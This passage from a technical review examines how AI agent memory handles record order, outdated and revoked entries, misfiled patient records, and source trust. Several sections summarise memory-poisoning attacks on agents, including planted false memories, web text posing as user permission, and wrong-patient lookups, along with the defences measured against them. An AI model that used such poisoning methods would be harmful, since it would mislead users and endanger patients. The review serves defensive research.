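| Material in the prompt | Correct, answerable questions (%) | Correct, false premise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete history | 57 | 14 |
| Latest admissions | 40 | 21 |
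| Excerpts | 60 | 22 |
| Extracted facts | 48 | 24 |
| Excerpts and facts | 62 | 25 |

Among the three models other than Mistral, searching for excerpts scored only about 3 points higher than using the complete history on answerable questions. Including Mistral lowers the average for the complete history to 45 percent, which makes search look much better. None of the methods made these models good at rejecting a false premise.

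Many of the questions are about the past, such as why doctors stopped a blood-thinning drug during a particular stay. A window of recent admissions is bound to do badly on those. In the blood-thinner example, the latest admissions included a later note that the drug had been restarted, which an agent would need to know before prescribing. The recent window could do better on a test of questions about current treatment, as the short window did in the safety tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues.

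### Copied notes and a doubtful diagnosis

Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, so the same finding can appear many times without anyone rechecking it. In Zeng and Zhang's experiments, repeating the previous breathing measurements as new input changed the estimate by only 0.7 points on average.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, lengthened the records of 300 hospital stays by inserting extra text between the notes. They then asked models to write the section of the discharge summary that describes the patient's time in hospital. Copied notes had little effect on the main model's summaries, even when they made up half of the record. Inserted summaries written by another model lowered the rated accuracy of the result by about 0.5 points on a five-point scale compared with copied snippets of the same length. That drop is about half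 the normal variation between two attempts. Copied notes that a model had rephrased caused no such loss, so the wording was not the cause. The loss seems to have come from the content that the AI summaries selected and repeated.

Liu and colleagues also ran the test that comes closest to measuring the effect of a single stray entry. They added a diagnosis found nowhere else in the record to a passage in one note, worded it as a possibility, and compared the results with those from the same passage without the diagnosis. The diagnosis carried over into 24.6 percent of the main model's summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and into 16.1 percent when it was one that rarely does, although the difference could be due to chance. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5 to 31.2 percent.

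The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and rarely presented it as confirmed, but this can still affect care. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases considered 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician judged that five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard summary-quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would miss the problem.

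### Notes about what a patient believes

A saved note can also influence an agent even if it contains no false information about the patient's body. For *User memory teaches health consumer AI to wrap a no in agreement*, Omar collected 13,176 responses from six commercial models to questions about dietary supplements. Each model answered both without saved notes and with a short file about the patient. One version of the file recorded that the patient believed in the supplement, had used it and wanted the model to acknowledge their interest.

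When this version of the file was always in the prompt, the share of responses with agreeable language rose from 21.5 to 40.2 percent. Much of that increase came from responses that echoed the file's words. Explicit endorsement or permission rose only from 4.9 to 6.8 percent, which could be due to chance. References to evidence fell from 42.1 to 36.1 percent. The saved belief changed the tone of the advice much more than its content. However, a patient who already wants the supplement may take a friendly tone as approval.

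When the models could choose whether to open the memory file, Claude Opus 4.7 opened it 82.7 percent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.9 percent, and the other four almost never. Because a note can only affect a model that reads it, a harmful note in such a file may regularly affect one model and have no effect on another.

### Records from another patient

Chan and colleagues also tested what happens when documents from other patients get mixed into the record. The accuracy of a model that read everything fell from 82.3 to 24.7 percent on LongHealth, a set of questions about long medical documents, and from 75.2 to 57.2 percent on a second set, EHRNoteQA. When a program removed documents with a different patient's identity, accuracy fell only from 82.5 to 82.0 percent on LongHealth and from 76.0 to 74.0 percent on EHRNoteQA.

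This filter works only if the identity attached to each document is correct. When a clerk files a letter in the wrong patient's folder, the folder's label still matches, and only details inside the letter reveal the mistake. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* (2025) tested whether agents notice such details. It gave an agent ten emergency-department records that were supposed to belong to one patient and had it copy the diagnosis codes into that patient's chart. The agent could write "UNKNOWN" if it was unsure. In some batches, the researchers gave one record another patient's complete header, changed one digit of its record number or altered the age.

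When a record had the wrong header, GPT-4.1 marked it as unknown in 17.4 percent of runs, and it never caught the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4 percent of the wrong headers and fewer than 1 percent of the smaller changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out responses in 12.6 percent of cases. Newer models may do better, but ordinary code can reliably compare two record numbers, so there is little reason to leave that check to a language model.

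None of these clinical studies isolates the effect of where the wrong entry appears. Liu and colleagues altered one note in a chronological series, but did not move the same doubtful diagnosis from an early note to a late one. Pan and colleagues did isolate the effect of the last record, but with six short records of earlier tasks. It is therefore unknown whether a wrong note does more damage when it is the latest entry in a long patient record.

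## Keeping the date, source and status of each record

Hiding the order of records from an agent would remove the advantage of later records, but the agent could no longer tell, for example, which of several addresses is current.

### Why an agent needs some information about order

Guo and colleagues prove how much an agent would lose. Suppose a memory holds $m$ different values of one fact and any of them is equally likely to be the latest, whatever its content. A reader that cannot see the order picks value $i$ with probability $p_i$. Because its choice is independent of which value came last, the probability that it picks the latest one is

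$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \cdot \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m}$$

since the $p_i$ add up to 1. A better model can change the individual $p_i$ but not the result. With ten addresses, any such reader is right 10 percent of the time. In the update tests described earlier, GPT-4o did far better than this with 64 old values, so models do use order, though imperfectly.

The proof assumes that a value's content gives no clue to its age. Real records often give clues, as in "I've just moved to Leeds". A date written in the record is a much better clue, and shuffling the records doesn't remove it.

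An agent could instead work out the current value as records arrive and keep only that, but models do this unreliably. On LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, GPT-5.4 answered 92 percent correctly with the full conversation in its prompt, but 77 percent with a limited memory that it maintained itself. When the conversation grew 24 times longer, accuracy with such a memory fell from 68 to 28 percent. Enlarging the memory in proportion did not detectably raise accuracy, although that comparison covered only 25 cases.

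### Two times for every record

A memory that keeps old values needs the event time of each one so that the agent can tell which is current. Arrival times show what the agent could have known at a given moment. In the hospital example, someone reviewing a decision made at 13:00 would need to leave out every record that arrived later, including the potassium of 6.1, which the laboratory filed at 14:00. With only event times, the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the agent had already seen the 6.1.

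Zep, the memory product that tracks time in a graph, stores each fact with its source, the time it became true and the time it stopped being true (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *Revoked but Still Authoritative*). An update marks the old fact as no longer valid but keeps it in the graph.

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, compare such designs by when they settle the current value and what they do with the value it replaces:

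| Design | When it settles the current value | What happens to the old value | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over all records | When a question arrives | Stays, with equal standing | The old value comes back |
| Overwriting, as in the original Mem0 | When a record arrives | Disappears | No way to undo a wrong update |
| Graph with validity times, as in Zep | When a record arrives | Stays, with an end date | No way to leave a conflict open or reverse a decision |
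| P-Mem, Qin and Lu's own design | When a record arrives | Stays, linked to its replacement | A wrong value stands until someone corrects it |

### An older document that arrives late

The out-of-order case from *Beyond Downstream QA* illustrates the effects of these choices. A customer's decision from March arrives before the January evaluation it was based on. The customer chose Fargate, an Amazon service for running software. According to the evaluation, one alternative, Lambda, can be slow to start, and another, EKS, is too complex for a team of four.

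The memory that the benchmark tested has a date check. For each new document, a language model decides whether to create a fact, update one, replace one or merely count the document as support. If the document is older than the fact's last update, the program turns any update or replacement into support. The table compares this rule with plain overwriting and with the result that the benchmark expects:

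| | After the March document | After the January document |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The customer chose Fargate | The customer is evaluating Lambda, Fargate and EKS |
| Date check | The customer chose Fargate | The customer chose Fargate (January document linked as support) |
| Expected | The customer chose Fargate | The customer chose Fargate, and rejected Lambda for slow starts and EKS for complexity |

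The date check preserves the decision but leaves the reasons out of the stored fact, because support does not change a fact's wording. Support also adds 0.1 to the memory's confidence in the fact, so a document from before the decision would raise its confidence that the customer had chosen Fargate.

The system with the date check scored 48.2 percent on this case, which means its memory contained about half of the expected statements on average. The benchmark has no results for the same system without the check, and it describes the overwritten decision as a possible failure without reporting how often it occurred. The check also depends on the model's earlier steps. Across all 30 benchmark cases, the model chose the right operation only 20 percent of the time, and it changed 22 percent of the facts that it should only have supported.

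### Undoing a wrong update

Checking dates doesn't help when the newest record is wrong. Suppose an agent records a client's budget as \$30,000, then records that it has risen to \$50,000. A week later the user says that the \$50,000 was a mistake, without repeating the old figure. A memory that overwrites old values has lost the \$30,000. A plain list still contains it but doesn't show that the \$50,000 replaced it.

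P-Mem stores that link. For each new record, a language model chooses one of several operations, none of which deletes anything:

| Operation | Current value afterwards | What happens to the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The new value | The old one stays, marked as superseded |
| Contest | The old value, marked as disputed | The new one stays as an alternative |
| Reject | The new value, or the previous one if there is no new value | The rejected one stays, marked as wrong |
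| Revoke | The value before the withdrawn one | The withdrawn one stays, marked as revoked |
| Resolve | Whichever disputed value the evidence supports | The others stay, marked as wrong |

Qin and Lu tested recovery with 140 cases in which an update gave an object the wrong location and a later message withdrew it. P-Mem restored the original location whenever it had recorded the wrong update. A version that deleted old values never did, because it no longer had the original location. A plain store of all the messages recovered the location in 98 percent of cases when the withdrawal came immediately and 92 percent when it came after 32 unrelated events. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the old value, and the link added a smaller amount. But Graphiti, the software underlying Zep, kept the old location and never restored it, because it has no operation for reopening a fact that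 has ended.

The links can also keep old values out of the prompt. When a search returns two conversation turns and one supersedes the other, P-Mem can drop the earlier one. These are the results on 78 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, using the small model Qwen3-4B:

| Memory | Correct answers (%) | Stale answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS, a rival system | 60.3 | 19.4 |
| P-Mem, all retrieved turns | 69.2 | 23.6 |
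| P-Mem, superseded turns dropped | 65.4 | 10.9 |

The 19.4 and 10.9 percent rates come from two different systems. Dropping superseded turns lowered P-Mem's own rate from 23.6 percent, but it also reduced accuracy by 3.8 points because some of those turns contained information the model still needed.

The loss was larger on questions that ask for a total, such as how many films a user has watched. Each new film looked like an update to the last one, so P-Mem dropped the earlier films. Accuracy on these questions fell from 29.3 to 15.2 percent, and accuracy on all 500 LongMemEval questions fell from 52.6 to 45.6 percent. A memory system has to distinguish new records that replace old ones from new records that add to them, and the two kinds can look alike.

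### Sorting the records before the model reads them

Qin and Lu also tested how well a model could work out the current value for itself. In a text simulation of household tasks, messages moved an object one to eight times, mixed with messages about four other objects. The model either read P-Mem's current value or received messages from a similarity search. The percentages of correct answers were:

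| Number of moves | P-Mem's current value | Messages in order of similarity | The same, with arrival numbers | The object's messages in arrival order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 73 | 98 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 43 | 80 | 99 |
| 8 | 100 | 25 | 64 | 94 |

The search nearly always found the relevant messages, so the errors in the third column came mainly from the order in which the model read them. Numbering the messages helped, but the model still had to sort them. Presenting them in the right order recovered nearly all the loss. Ordinary code can sort records by date, so a developer can get much of this benefit without a new kind of memory. A stronger model than Qwen3-4B might need less help.

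A second test, which streams hundreds to thousands of made-up facts, many of which later ones override, gave a similar result. Adding arrival numbers to a plain store raised accuracy on questions about one fact from 71–86 percent to 90–94 percent, about as high as P-Mem. P-Mem still did better on questions that combine several facts. On the shortest stream, it answered 41 percent of those correctly, compared with 14 percent for the numbered store, because the model with the numbered store had to find the current value again at every step.

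P-Mem was less successful at keeping values current when they came from ordinary conversation. When Qwen3-4B wrote the memory, answers based only on the stored values were out of date 33 percent of the time. A larger model lowered this to 20 percent but stored 20,141 facts under 18,050 different names. Most facts therefore had no earlier value recorded under the same name, and an old value could remain in memory under a slightly different one.

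All of these tests delivered updates in the order they happened. P-Mem uses arrival order to decide which value is current, so the late potassium result of 6.1 would replace the 4.8. The 4.8 would stay in memory, but the agent would report 6.1 until someone noticed the mistake. Qin and Lu leave late and backdated records to future work.

### Current and historical stores for patients

*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) presents STAM, a clinical memory that can correctly file a record that arrives late. STAM has one store for the patient's current state and another for history. When an entry arrives, a language model uses its content and timing to classify it as describing the present or the past. An entry about an earlier state can go straight into the historical store without displacing anything.

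A new entry can also make records on other subjects outdated. If a doctor stops a drug, the plan to monitor its side effects may no longer apply, even though the two notes share few words. STAM therefore links records through clinical relations, such as "treatment for" and "monitoring for". For each new entry, it checks the records with similar wording and those one link away. If a current record no longer applies, STAM moves it to the historical store with the reason and a link to its replacement, if there is one.

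On conversations with simulated patients, Haghifam and colleagues compared the records that STAM moved with those it should have moved:

| Method | Replacements found (%) | Records wrongly moved to history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STAM | 53.9 | 7.6 |
| STAM, similar wording only | 51.6 | 12.3 |
| Fixed rule | 28.6 | 17.6 |

The fixed rule allowed newer records to replace older ones for every kind of fact except individual events. STAM did much better, but it still missed nearly half of the replacements. The clinical links mainly prevented records from being moved to the historical store by mistake. On a second benchmark, built from real hospital data, removing the links raised the share of records there from 24 to 63 percent.

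Better filing did not consistently produce better answers. These are GPT-5's scores on four clinical benchmarks, which use different measures:

| Benchmark | Complete record in the prompt | STAM |
|---|---|---|
| MedMemoryBench | 63.2 | 52.9 |
| MedLoCoMo | 42.5 | 36.9 |
| MIMIC-QA | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| ClinicalBench | 51.8 | 49.0 |

The complete record did better on three of the four, even though two thirds of the MedMemoryBench records were too long and lost their oldest entries. Part of the reason is that STAM passes on only a selection of what it stores. When it passed on everything, its MedMemoryBench score rose to 63.8. STAM also relied on a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for its filing decisions, and Haghifam and colleagues did not test a stronger one.

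Some questions required the historical store. With only the current store, GPT-5's score on MIMIC-QA fell from 85.3 to 53.5, while its scores on MedLoCoMo and ClinicalBench rose slightly. A label such as "historical" should therefore keep a record out of some decisions without removing it from memory.

### Revoked records that still reach the agent

A status label protects the agent only if the search uses it. Shen and colleagues tested this with pairs of workplace policies. In one pair, an old policy allowed a software release with one reviewer's approval, and a newer policy ruled that out. They stored both policies, marked the old one as revoked in the memory system's own format and asked an ordinary question. They then had an agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They used nine scenarios, nine models and five memory systems.

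Two of the systems, Graphiti with default settings and Mem0 with its default filter switched off, returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1 percent of 1,620 trials, but never when the search excluded revoked records. The agents received only the text of each policy, without its date or status, so they had no reliable way to tell which one was in force.

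Telling the agent to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2 percent, because the prompt still did not show which facts were superseded. Shen and colleagues suggest that the revoked policies ranked first because their wording was more absolute, such as "must be blocked" rather than "are monitored".

The status label may also be missing from the stored record or from the search results. When the researchers supplied the change of policy only as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in 4 of 9 scenarios, and Zep did so in 6. Mem0 and two other systems stored both policies and marked neither. Zep did not return the label with its search results, so an application built on it could not filter by status.

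Shen and colleagues then wrote a program that withholds outdated records from the agent. When two conflicting records had no dates, an early version treated their order in the search results as chronological. Searches sort by relevance, so the program withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one. On a system where agents had previously made no unsafe choices, they made one every time with this version. The final version keeps both records and reports the conflict.

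### Ranking records by source

A record can have a genuine recent date and a current status and still be false, so the memory also needs to keep each record's source. The obvious way to use the source is to rank records from trusted sources higher. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this method in Aegis, a memory system from the author's own company.

The attack added 360 false memories, about 1.2 percent of all records, to the histories behind 120 LongMemEval questions. They were plain statements phrased like the questions, such as one giving the wrong number of music playlists. Accuracy fell from 85 to 30 percent. A filter Aegis uses to detect malicious text accepted all 360 because they contained no instructions or other suspicious features.

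Aegis adds a term for the source to each record's search score. Leaving out the smaller terms, the score is

$$\text{score} = w_s \cdot \text{similarity} + w_t \cdot \text{trust}$$

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. An untrusted record outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity is greater than $0.7\,w_t / w_s$. The false memories led the genuine evidence by about 0.32. The table also includes a second test without an attacker, in which the true evidence itself came from an untrusted source:

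| Weights ($w_t$, $w_s$) | Lead that an untrusted record needs | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy with true but untrusted evidence, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source ignored | – | 30.0 | 85.8 |
| 0.15, 0.60 (default) | 0.175 | 31.7 | Not tested |
| 0.35, 0.45 | 0.544 | 47.5 | 4.2 |

The default weight had no clear effect because the false memories' lead was too large for it to overcome. The higher weight helped against the attack, but in the second test it kept every piece of true evidence out of the prompt. An additive term for recency has the same weakness, as in the allergy example.

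Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, since an attacker can increase a false record's similarity by copying the wording of the likely question. This is plausible, but Karunanidhi tested only two weights, and a weight between them might have blocked these particular memories while losing less of the true evidence. Karunanidhi also proposes limiting the share of the prompt that untrusted records can fill, but did not test this.

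### Limiting what an untrusted record can be used for

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a record's source to decide which questions the record may help answer. For example, a web page might state that the user has approved a supplier. This record is useful if the user asks what the page said, but it should not count as the user's own decision.

SAFE-Mem assigns each claim one of five kinds, ordered by how much it can affect the agent's behaviour: description, attribute (a fact about someone), preference, rule and permission. The source sets an upper limit. The user's own messages can establish any kind, but web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs can establish only descriptions. The level at which the agent may use a claim is

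$$\text{level} = \min(\text{kind},\ \text{authority of the source})$$

The claim about the supplier is worded as a permission but comes from a web page, so its level is "description". When a request arrives, a model determines the level the answer requires, and the program removes every claim below that level before ranking the rest. For claims above the "description" level, the source must also have authority over the person concerned, so one user's messages cannot set another user's preferences. The user can raise a claim's level by explicitly asking the agent to remember it.

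In tests with GPT-5.6 Terra, SAFE-Mem stored the planted claim in 38 percent of attacks, but the claim reached the prompt for the attacker's target question in only 1.1 percent, compared with 30.2 percent without a defence. SAFE-Mem reduced the attack success rate from 26.7 to 2.6 percent. That is still higher than the 1.1 percent of attacks in which the claim reached the prompt, so some of the remaining successes may be grading errors or answers that matched the attacker's aim for another reason.

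Blocking everything derived from outside sources worked about as well against attacks as SAFE-Mem, with 2.7 percent of attacks succeeding. But the agent then recalled only 9.6 percent of what users had asked it to remember, compared with 86.3 percent with SAFE-Mem. On GPT-4o-mini, disguising a document's text as a request from the user raised the attack success rate from 49.8 to 63.4 percent without a defence, but only from 6.2 to 7.6 percent with SAFE-Mem.

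Li and colleagues also tested a hospital-records agent whose users share a memory, using an attack that makes the agent look up the wrong patient. The agent still wrote code for the wrong patient on 72 percent of the targeted questions, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of that code from running. It did so because the wrong patient's identifier came only from another user's records, which had no authority over the request.

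SAFE-Mem controls who can establish a claim, but does not check whether the claim is true. A user's mistake keeps full authority, and so does a false claim that an attacker persuades the user to save. A hospital would also need to change the rules before relying on them, because they give a laboratory's report the same low authority as any web page. It would have to specify which sources can establish facts about a patient, and one of those sources could still supply a letter that a clerk had filed under the wrong name.

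## Limiting how much any single record can decide

A letter filed under the wrong name can have a correct date, a trusted source and a current status, so labels won't stop an agent from acting on it. The agent can still limit the damage by combining records so that no single one has too much influence, but it may then ignore a true record of something new.

### How far one record can move the result

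Return to the ten estimates between 0 and 1 and the alarm that goes off above 0.5. One way to compare rules is to ask how far the result can move when one record changes and the other nine stay the same. Another is to start with ten records of 0.2 and count how many must rise to 0.9 to set off the alarm, if an attacker can choose their places in the sequence:

| Rule | Largest change from one record | Records needed for the alarm |
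|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1 | 1 |
| Running average, $a = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Running average, $a = 0.1$ | 0.39 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 5 |
| Median | Depends on the other records | 5 |

A running average gives the last record weight $a$, and it can give the first record more than that if $a$ is small. A mean of $n$ records gives each one weight $1/n$.

The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values. It does no better than the mean here because the scale stops at 1, but potassium readings have no such limit. If nine readings are 4.8 and someone types the tenth as 48, the mean is 9.1 but the median is still 4.8. An attacker has to change about half the records to move the median far. This protection depends on the other records agreeing. If they are split evenly between high and low values, one more record can decide the result.

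Suppose nine notes say that a patient has no known allergies. The patient then has a severe reaction to penicillin, and a tenth note records it. A majority rule would ignore the allergy by nine votes to one, and would keep ignoring it until ten notes mentioned it. But the older notes are not evidence against the new one, because they describe the time before the reaction.

A safer rule treats the patient as allergic if any valid record reports an allergy, until a clinician rules it out. This rule gives the same answer whatever order the records are in, yet a single record can determine that answer. Order invariance and limited influence are therefore separate properties. The rule also accepts false allergy records, which usually lead to a less suitable antibiotic, but this is less harmful than missing a true allergy, which can kill the patient.

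A mean or median suits repeated noisy measurements of something that stays the same, and the median is better if typing errors are likely. For a fact that a single event can change, such as an address or an allergy, the agent has to accept one record and rely on checks of its date and source. For a quantity that changes gradually, the agent can use the median of the three latest readings by event time. This median filters out one odd reading but shifts when a second one agrees with it, so the agent has to wait for that second reading before it registers a real change.

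### A smoothed warning signal for ward patients

Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, used a running average in deciding when an agent should call for more urgent care. Fixed rules turn each hour's vital signs, mental state and urine output into a score from 0 to 1, and the agent calls for more urgent care when the score reaches 0.6. The language model only writes the accompanying notes, so the experiment tests the formula more than the model.

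On synthetic patients, the largest hourly jump in the score averaged 0.382 without memory and 0.126 with a running average that gave each new hour a weight of 0.3. The largest jump averaged 0.223 in a version with added momentum, which carries part of each change into the next hour.

Smoothing can delay escalation. Under the published rules, a patient with low blood pressure, low oxygen and fast breathing scores 0.68, which triggers escalation at once without smoothing. If the patient was healthy until then, the running average doesn't pass the 0.6 threshold until the seventh hourly reading. Subaharan and colleagues present the smoothed signal as a way to show clinicians how long concern has been rising, and do not claim that it improves the timing of escalation.

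The momentum version was meant to respond faster to worsening than to improvement. As written, its formula uses the faster rate whenever any of three components falls. The faster rate therefore applies both when "stability" falls, which means the patient is worse, and when "urgency" falls, which means the patient is better.

### Reading the records in several orders

An agent can control the order in which the model reads text records, even though it can't take their median as it could with numbers. The simplest method is to sort the records the same way every time, for instance by identifier. The model then receives the same prompt whatever order the records arrived in. However, the record that sorts last still gets any advantage that position gives. If the program sorts by something an outsider can choose, such as a title or a date, an attacker can choose a value that puts their record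 last.

Shuffling the records before each reading removes the fixed advantage, so the distribution of answers no longer depends on arrival order. Two readings can still disagree, but taking the most common answer from several readings makes the result steadier. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 70 percent of orders, the majority answer from five random orders will be right 84 percent of the time. But if the model is right in only 40 percent of orders, voting lowers its accuracy to 32 percent.

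A vote over every possible order gives the strongest guarantee against order effects, because any starting order leads to the same set of prompts. The result can then vary only through randomness in the model's answers and in breaking ties. However, $k$ records have $k!$ orders, so four records need 24 readings and ten need more than 3.6 million.

In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) mention a vote over rotations of the records, which takes less compute because it needs only $k$ readings, but doesn't guarantee the same answer for every starting order. Three records in the order ABC give the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB. If they start as ACB, the rotations are ACB, CBA and BAC, so the model reads three different prompts and could reach a different answer.

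Voting over orders does not limit the influence of a false record's content, because the record appears in every prompt. If the content leads the model to the same wrong answer in every order, that answer receives every vote.

### Answering from each record separately

An agent can limit the influence of any single record's content by having the model answer from one record at a time and then combining the answers. *MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences for agent memory, describes RobustRAG as a method of this kind for documents found by a search.

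With a simple majority vote, each record controls one vote. Let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. If an attacker adds $k$ records, the leading answer is safe when

$$v_1 - v_2 > k$$

If the attacker alters $k$ existing records, each can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so the lead must be greater than $2k$. With seven votes to one, the answer survives five added records or two altered ones. Many searches return a fixed number of records, so a planted record can push out a genuine one, which does as much damage as altering it.

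The single allergy note would still lose the vote. Reading records separately also fails when the answer depends on several of them together. To judge whether treatment lowered a patient's potassium, the model needs the measurements from before and after treatment and the nurse's note of when treatment began.

A design called Parallel Context Windows separates records within a single call to the model by blocking attention between documents and giving them all the same positions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, tested it on Llama-3-8B, which had to choose the better of two answers to reasoning problems. Accuracy was 56.5 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for the ordinary model on shuffled answers and 50 percent for guessing. Comparing two answers is difficult if the model cannot refer to one while reading the other.

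### Attention that ignores the order of items

Wang and colleagues propose a different method, PINE, which removes the influence of document order without further training, while still letting documents exchange information. In every layer, each document can attend to all the others, and the words within a document keep their order. PINE measures how strongly the documents attend to one another before adding position information, and adjusts for length so that long documents gain no advantage. For each document, it then gives the others new positions, with the most strongly attended one nearest to it.

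None of these steps uses a document's position in the original prompt, so if a layer's input doesn't depend on the order of the documents, its output doesn't either. The first layer starts from the words alone, so the order doesn't affect the output of any layer or the final answer.

PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing with two documents and about eight times as long with 20, in code that Wang and colleagues had not optimised. It raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy on the reasoning problems from 78.9 to 87.6 percent, but the gain across all question types in that test was only 1.4 points. When the model had to find an answer among several documents, PINE was 1.2 points better than ordinary processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points worse with 20. Wang and colleagues suspect that PINE's measure of importance becomes less accurate with many documents, which would matter for an agent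 that retrieves dozens of records.

Set-LLM, by Egressy and Stühmer, changes the model and then retrains it. It numbers the words of every item in a set from the same starting position, so no item comes first. It also blocks attention between the items. Otherwise, the model could not tell "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", because the same words would have the same positions in both.

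Egressy and Stühmer prove that the model's output does not depend on the order of the items. In practice, computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different results, and the differences build up from layer to layer. The guarantee therefore needs higher numerical precision, which makes the model slower. They saw no inconsistencies with 32-bit numbers.

They tested the design on multiple-choice questions. These are the results for the small model Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, after training on that task:

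| Method | Readings per question | Average accuracy over all orders (%) | Right in every order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1 | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| Vote over all orders | 24 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Set-LLM | 1 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Set-LLM with extra training data | 1 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

The same extra data raised the ordinary model's average only to 56.3 percent. Across five models and four sets of questions, Set-LLM with extra data beat voting in 16 of 20 comparisons. Set-LLM blocks the same attention as Parallel Context Windows, so the poor results of Parallel Context Windows may come partly from using a model that was never trained with that attention blocked.

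These guarantees cover only the records in the prompt, so they cannot restore a record that the memory discarded because of arrival order. They also do not cap a record's influence. In PINE, a planted record that attracts strong attention would get the nearest position. As with any method that hides order, the records need dates in their text.

Neither study tested an agent's memory. Set-LLM's tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and PINE's used models from 2024. Newer models may benefit less, since GPT-5.2's accuracy varied with position by only 2.1 points in the document test described earlier. Users of most commercial models cannot apply these methods or attention repair, because they cannot change how attention works.

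### Testing an update before accepting it

An agent can also check changes to its memory before they take effect. *The Past Is Prologue* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Janus, a program that works with an existing memory system. After each task, the memory system proposes a new version of the memory, and Janus either accepts it or keeps the old one.

To save time, Janus tests only updates that break with the recent trend. It turns each version of the memory into a vector $\phi(M)$. With $M_{t-1}$ for the old version and $\hat{M}_t$ for the proposed one, it calculates the direction of the change and a running average of earlier directions:

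$$z_t = \phi(\hat{M}_t) - \phi(M_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,z_t$$

If the cosine similarity between $z_t$ and $m_{t-1}$ is negative, Janus compares the old and proposed memories on up to 25 earlier tasks. Twelve represent the whole history, eight are tasks where the choice of memory previously changed the result, and five are recent. In one case, the old memory scored 58.3 percent and the proposed one 25.0 percent, so Janus kept the old one. In another, the old memory scored 53.3 percent and the proposed one 86.7 percent, so Janus accepted the update.

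Over six benchmarks, Janus raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 points, depending on the model and memory system. On the science benchmark GPQA, it raised one system from 73.4 to 81.5 percent. Testing updates about as often but at random moments gave 77.4 percent, so roughly half the gain came from testing at all, not from its timing. Storing 25 tasks instead of 20 lowered accuracy to 76.9 percent, and storing 50 lowered it to 78.5. This sensitivity to small changes in the settings suggests that the 81.5 percent is partly luck.

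The testing is expensive. On GPQA, Janus tested 72 percent of updates, which meant about 18 replayed tasks for every new one.

Chen and colleagues also shuffled the tasks into five different orders and measured final accuracy on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They report higher accuracy and less variation between orders with Janus, but show the spread only in a chart. The evidence is thin, because one system's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 93.2 to 93.9 percent in the main experiment, a gain of less than one problem out of about 114 in the test set.

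Janus could reject a correct update after a real change. If a shop shortens its returns period, a memory with the new period will do worse on old tasks whose recorded answers use the old period. The five recent tasks only partly offset this. An attacker could also try a series of small changes in the same direction, because Janus accepts small changes without testing them.

### Comparing retrieved records with one another

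A-MemGuard checks records when the agent retrieves them. A language model writes out the reasoning each record would lead to, and A-MemGuard drops records whose reasoning looks unsafe or conflicts with the rest. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a lesson for similar cases. Like taking a median, this reduces the influence of a record that differs from the others.

Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard to their tests of interference with memory formation. They compared it with simpler filters and with Task Shield, a defence that checks whether the agent's behaviour still serves the user's task. These are the attack success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in percent:

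| Defence | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 56.8 |
| Keyword filter | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 56.8 |
| Language model as judge | 30.7 | 65.3 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 53.6 |
| Task Shield | 30.3 | 60.7 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 53.0 |
| A-MemGuard | 31.7 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 69.9 | 21.4 |

A-MemGuard sharply reduced the effect of order but did little against the other attacks. In the evidence tests, three of the four records were forgeries, so a check based on agreement between records would tend to favor the forgeries. In the selection tests, the records the attacker chose were all true, and the records that could have contradicted them were missing. The order tests left true records on both sides, which may explain why comparing them helped.

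The keyword filter had no effect because neither true records nor plausible forgeries contain suspicious phrases. A-MemGuard also made the model wrongly answer 2.4 percent of the questions it had answered correctly with a clean memory and no defence.

Checking the reasoning behind every record takes time. Liu and colleagues tested four models on multi-step questions while an attacker planted false records. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's average success at the retrieval stage from 46.7 to 30.5 percent, but raised the average time per task from 23 to 78 seconds. Their method, MIND, uses a small trained classifier instead of repeated calls to a language model, and it reduced the rate to 19.6 percent without adding noticeable time. However, MIND's training data included poisoned records from one of the two attacks in the study, so it may do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

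### The cost of defences in ordinary use

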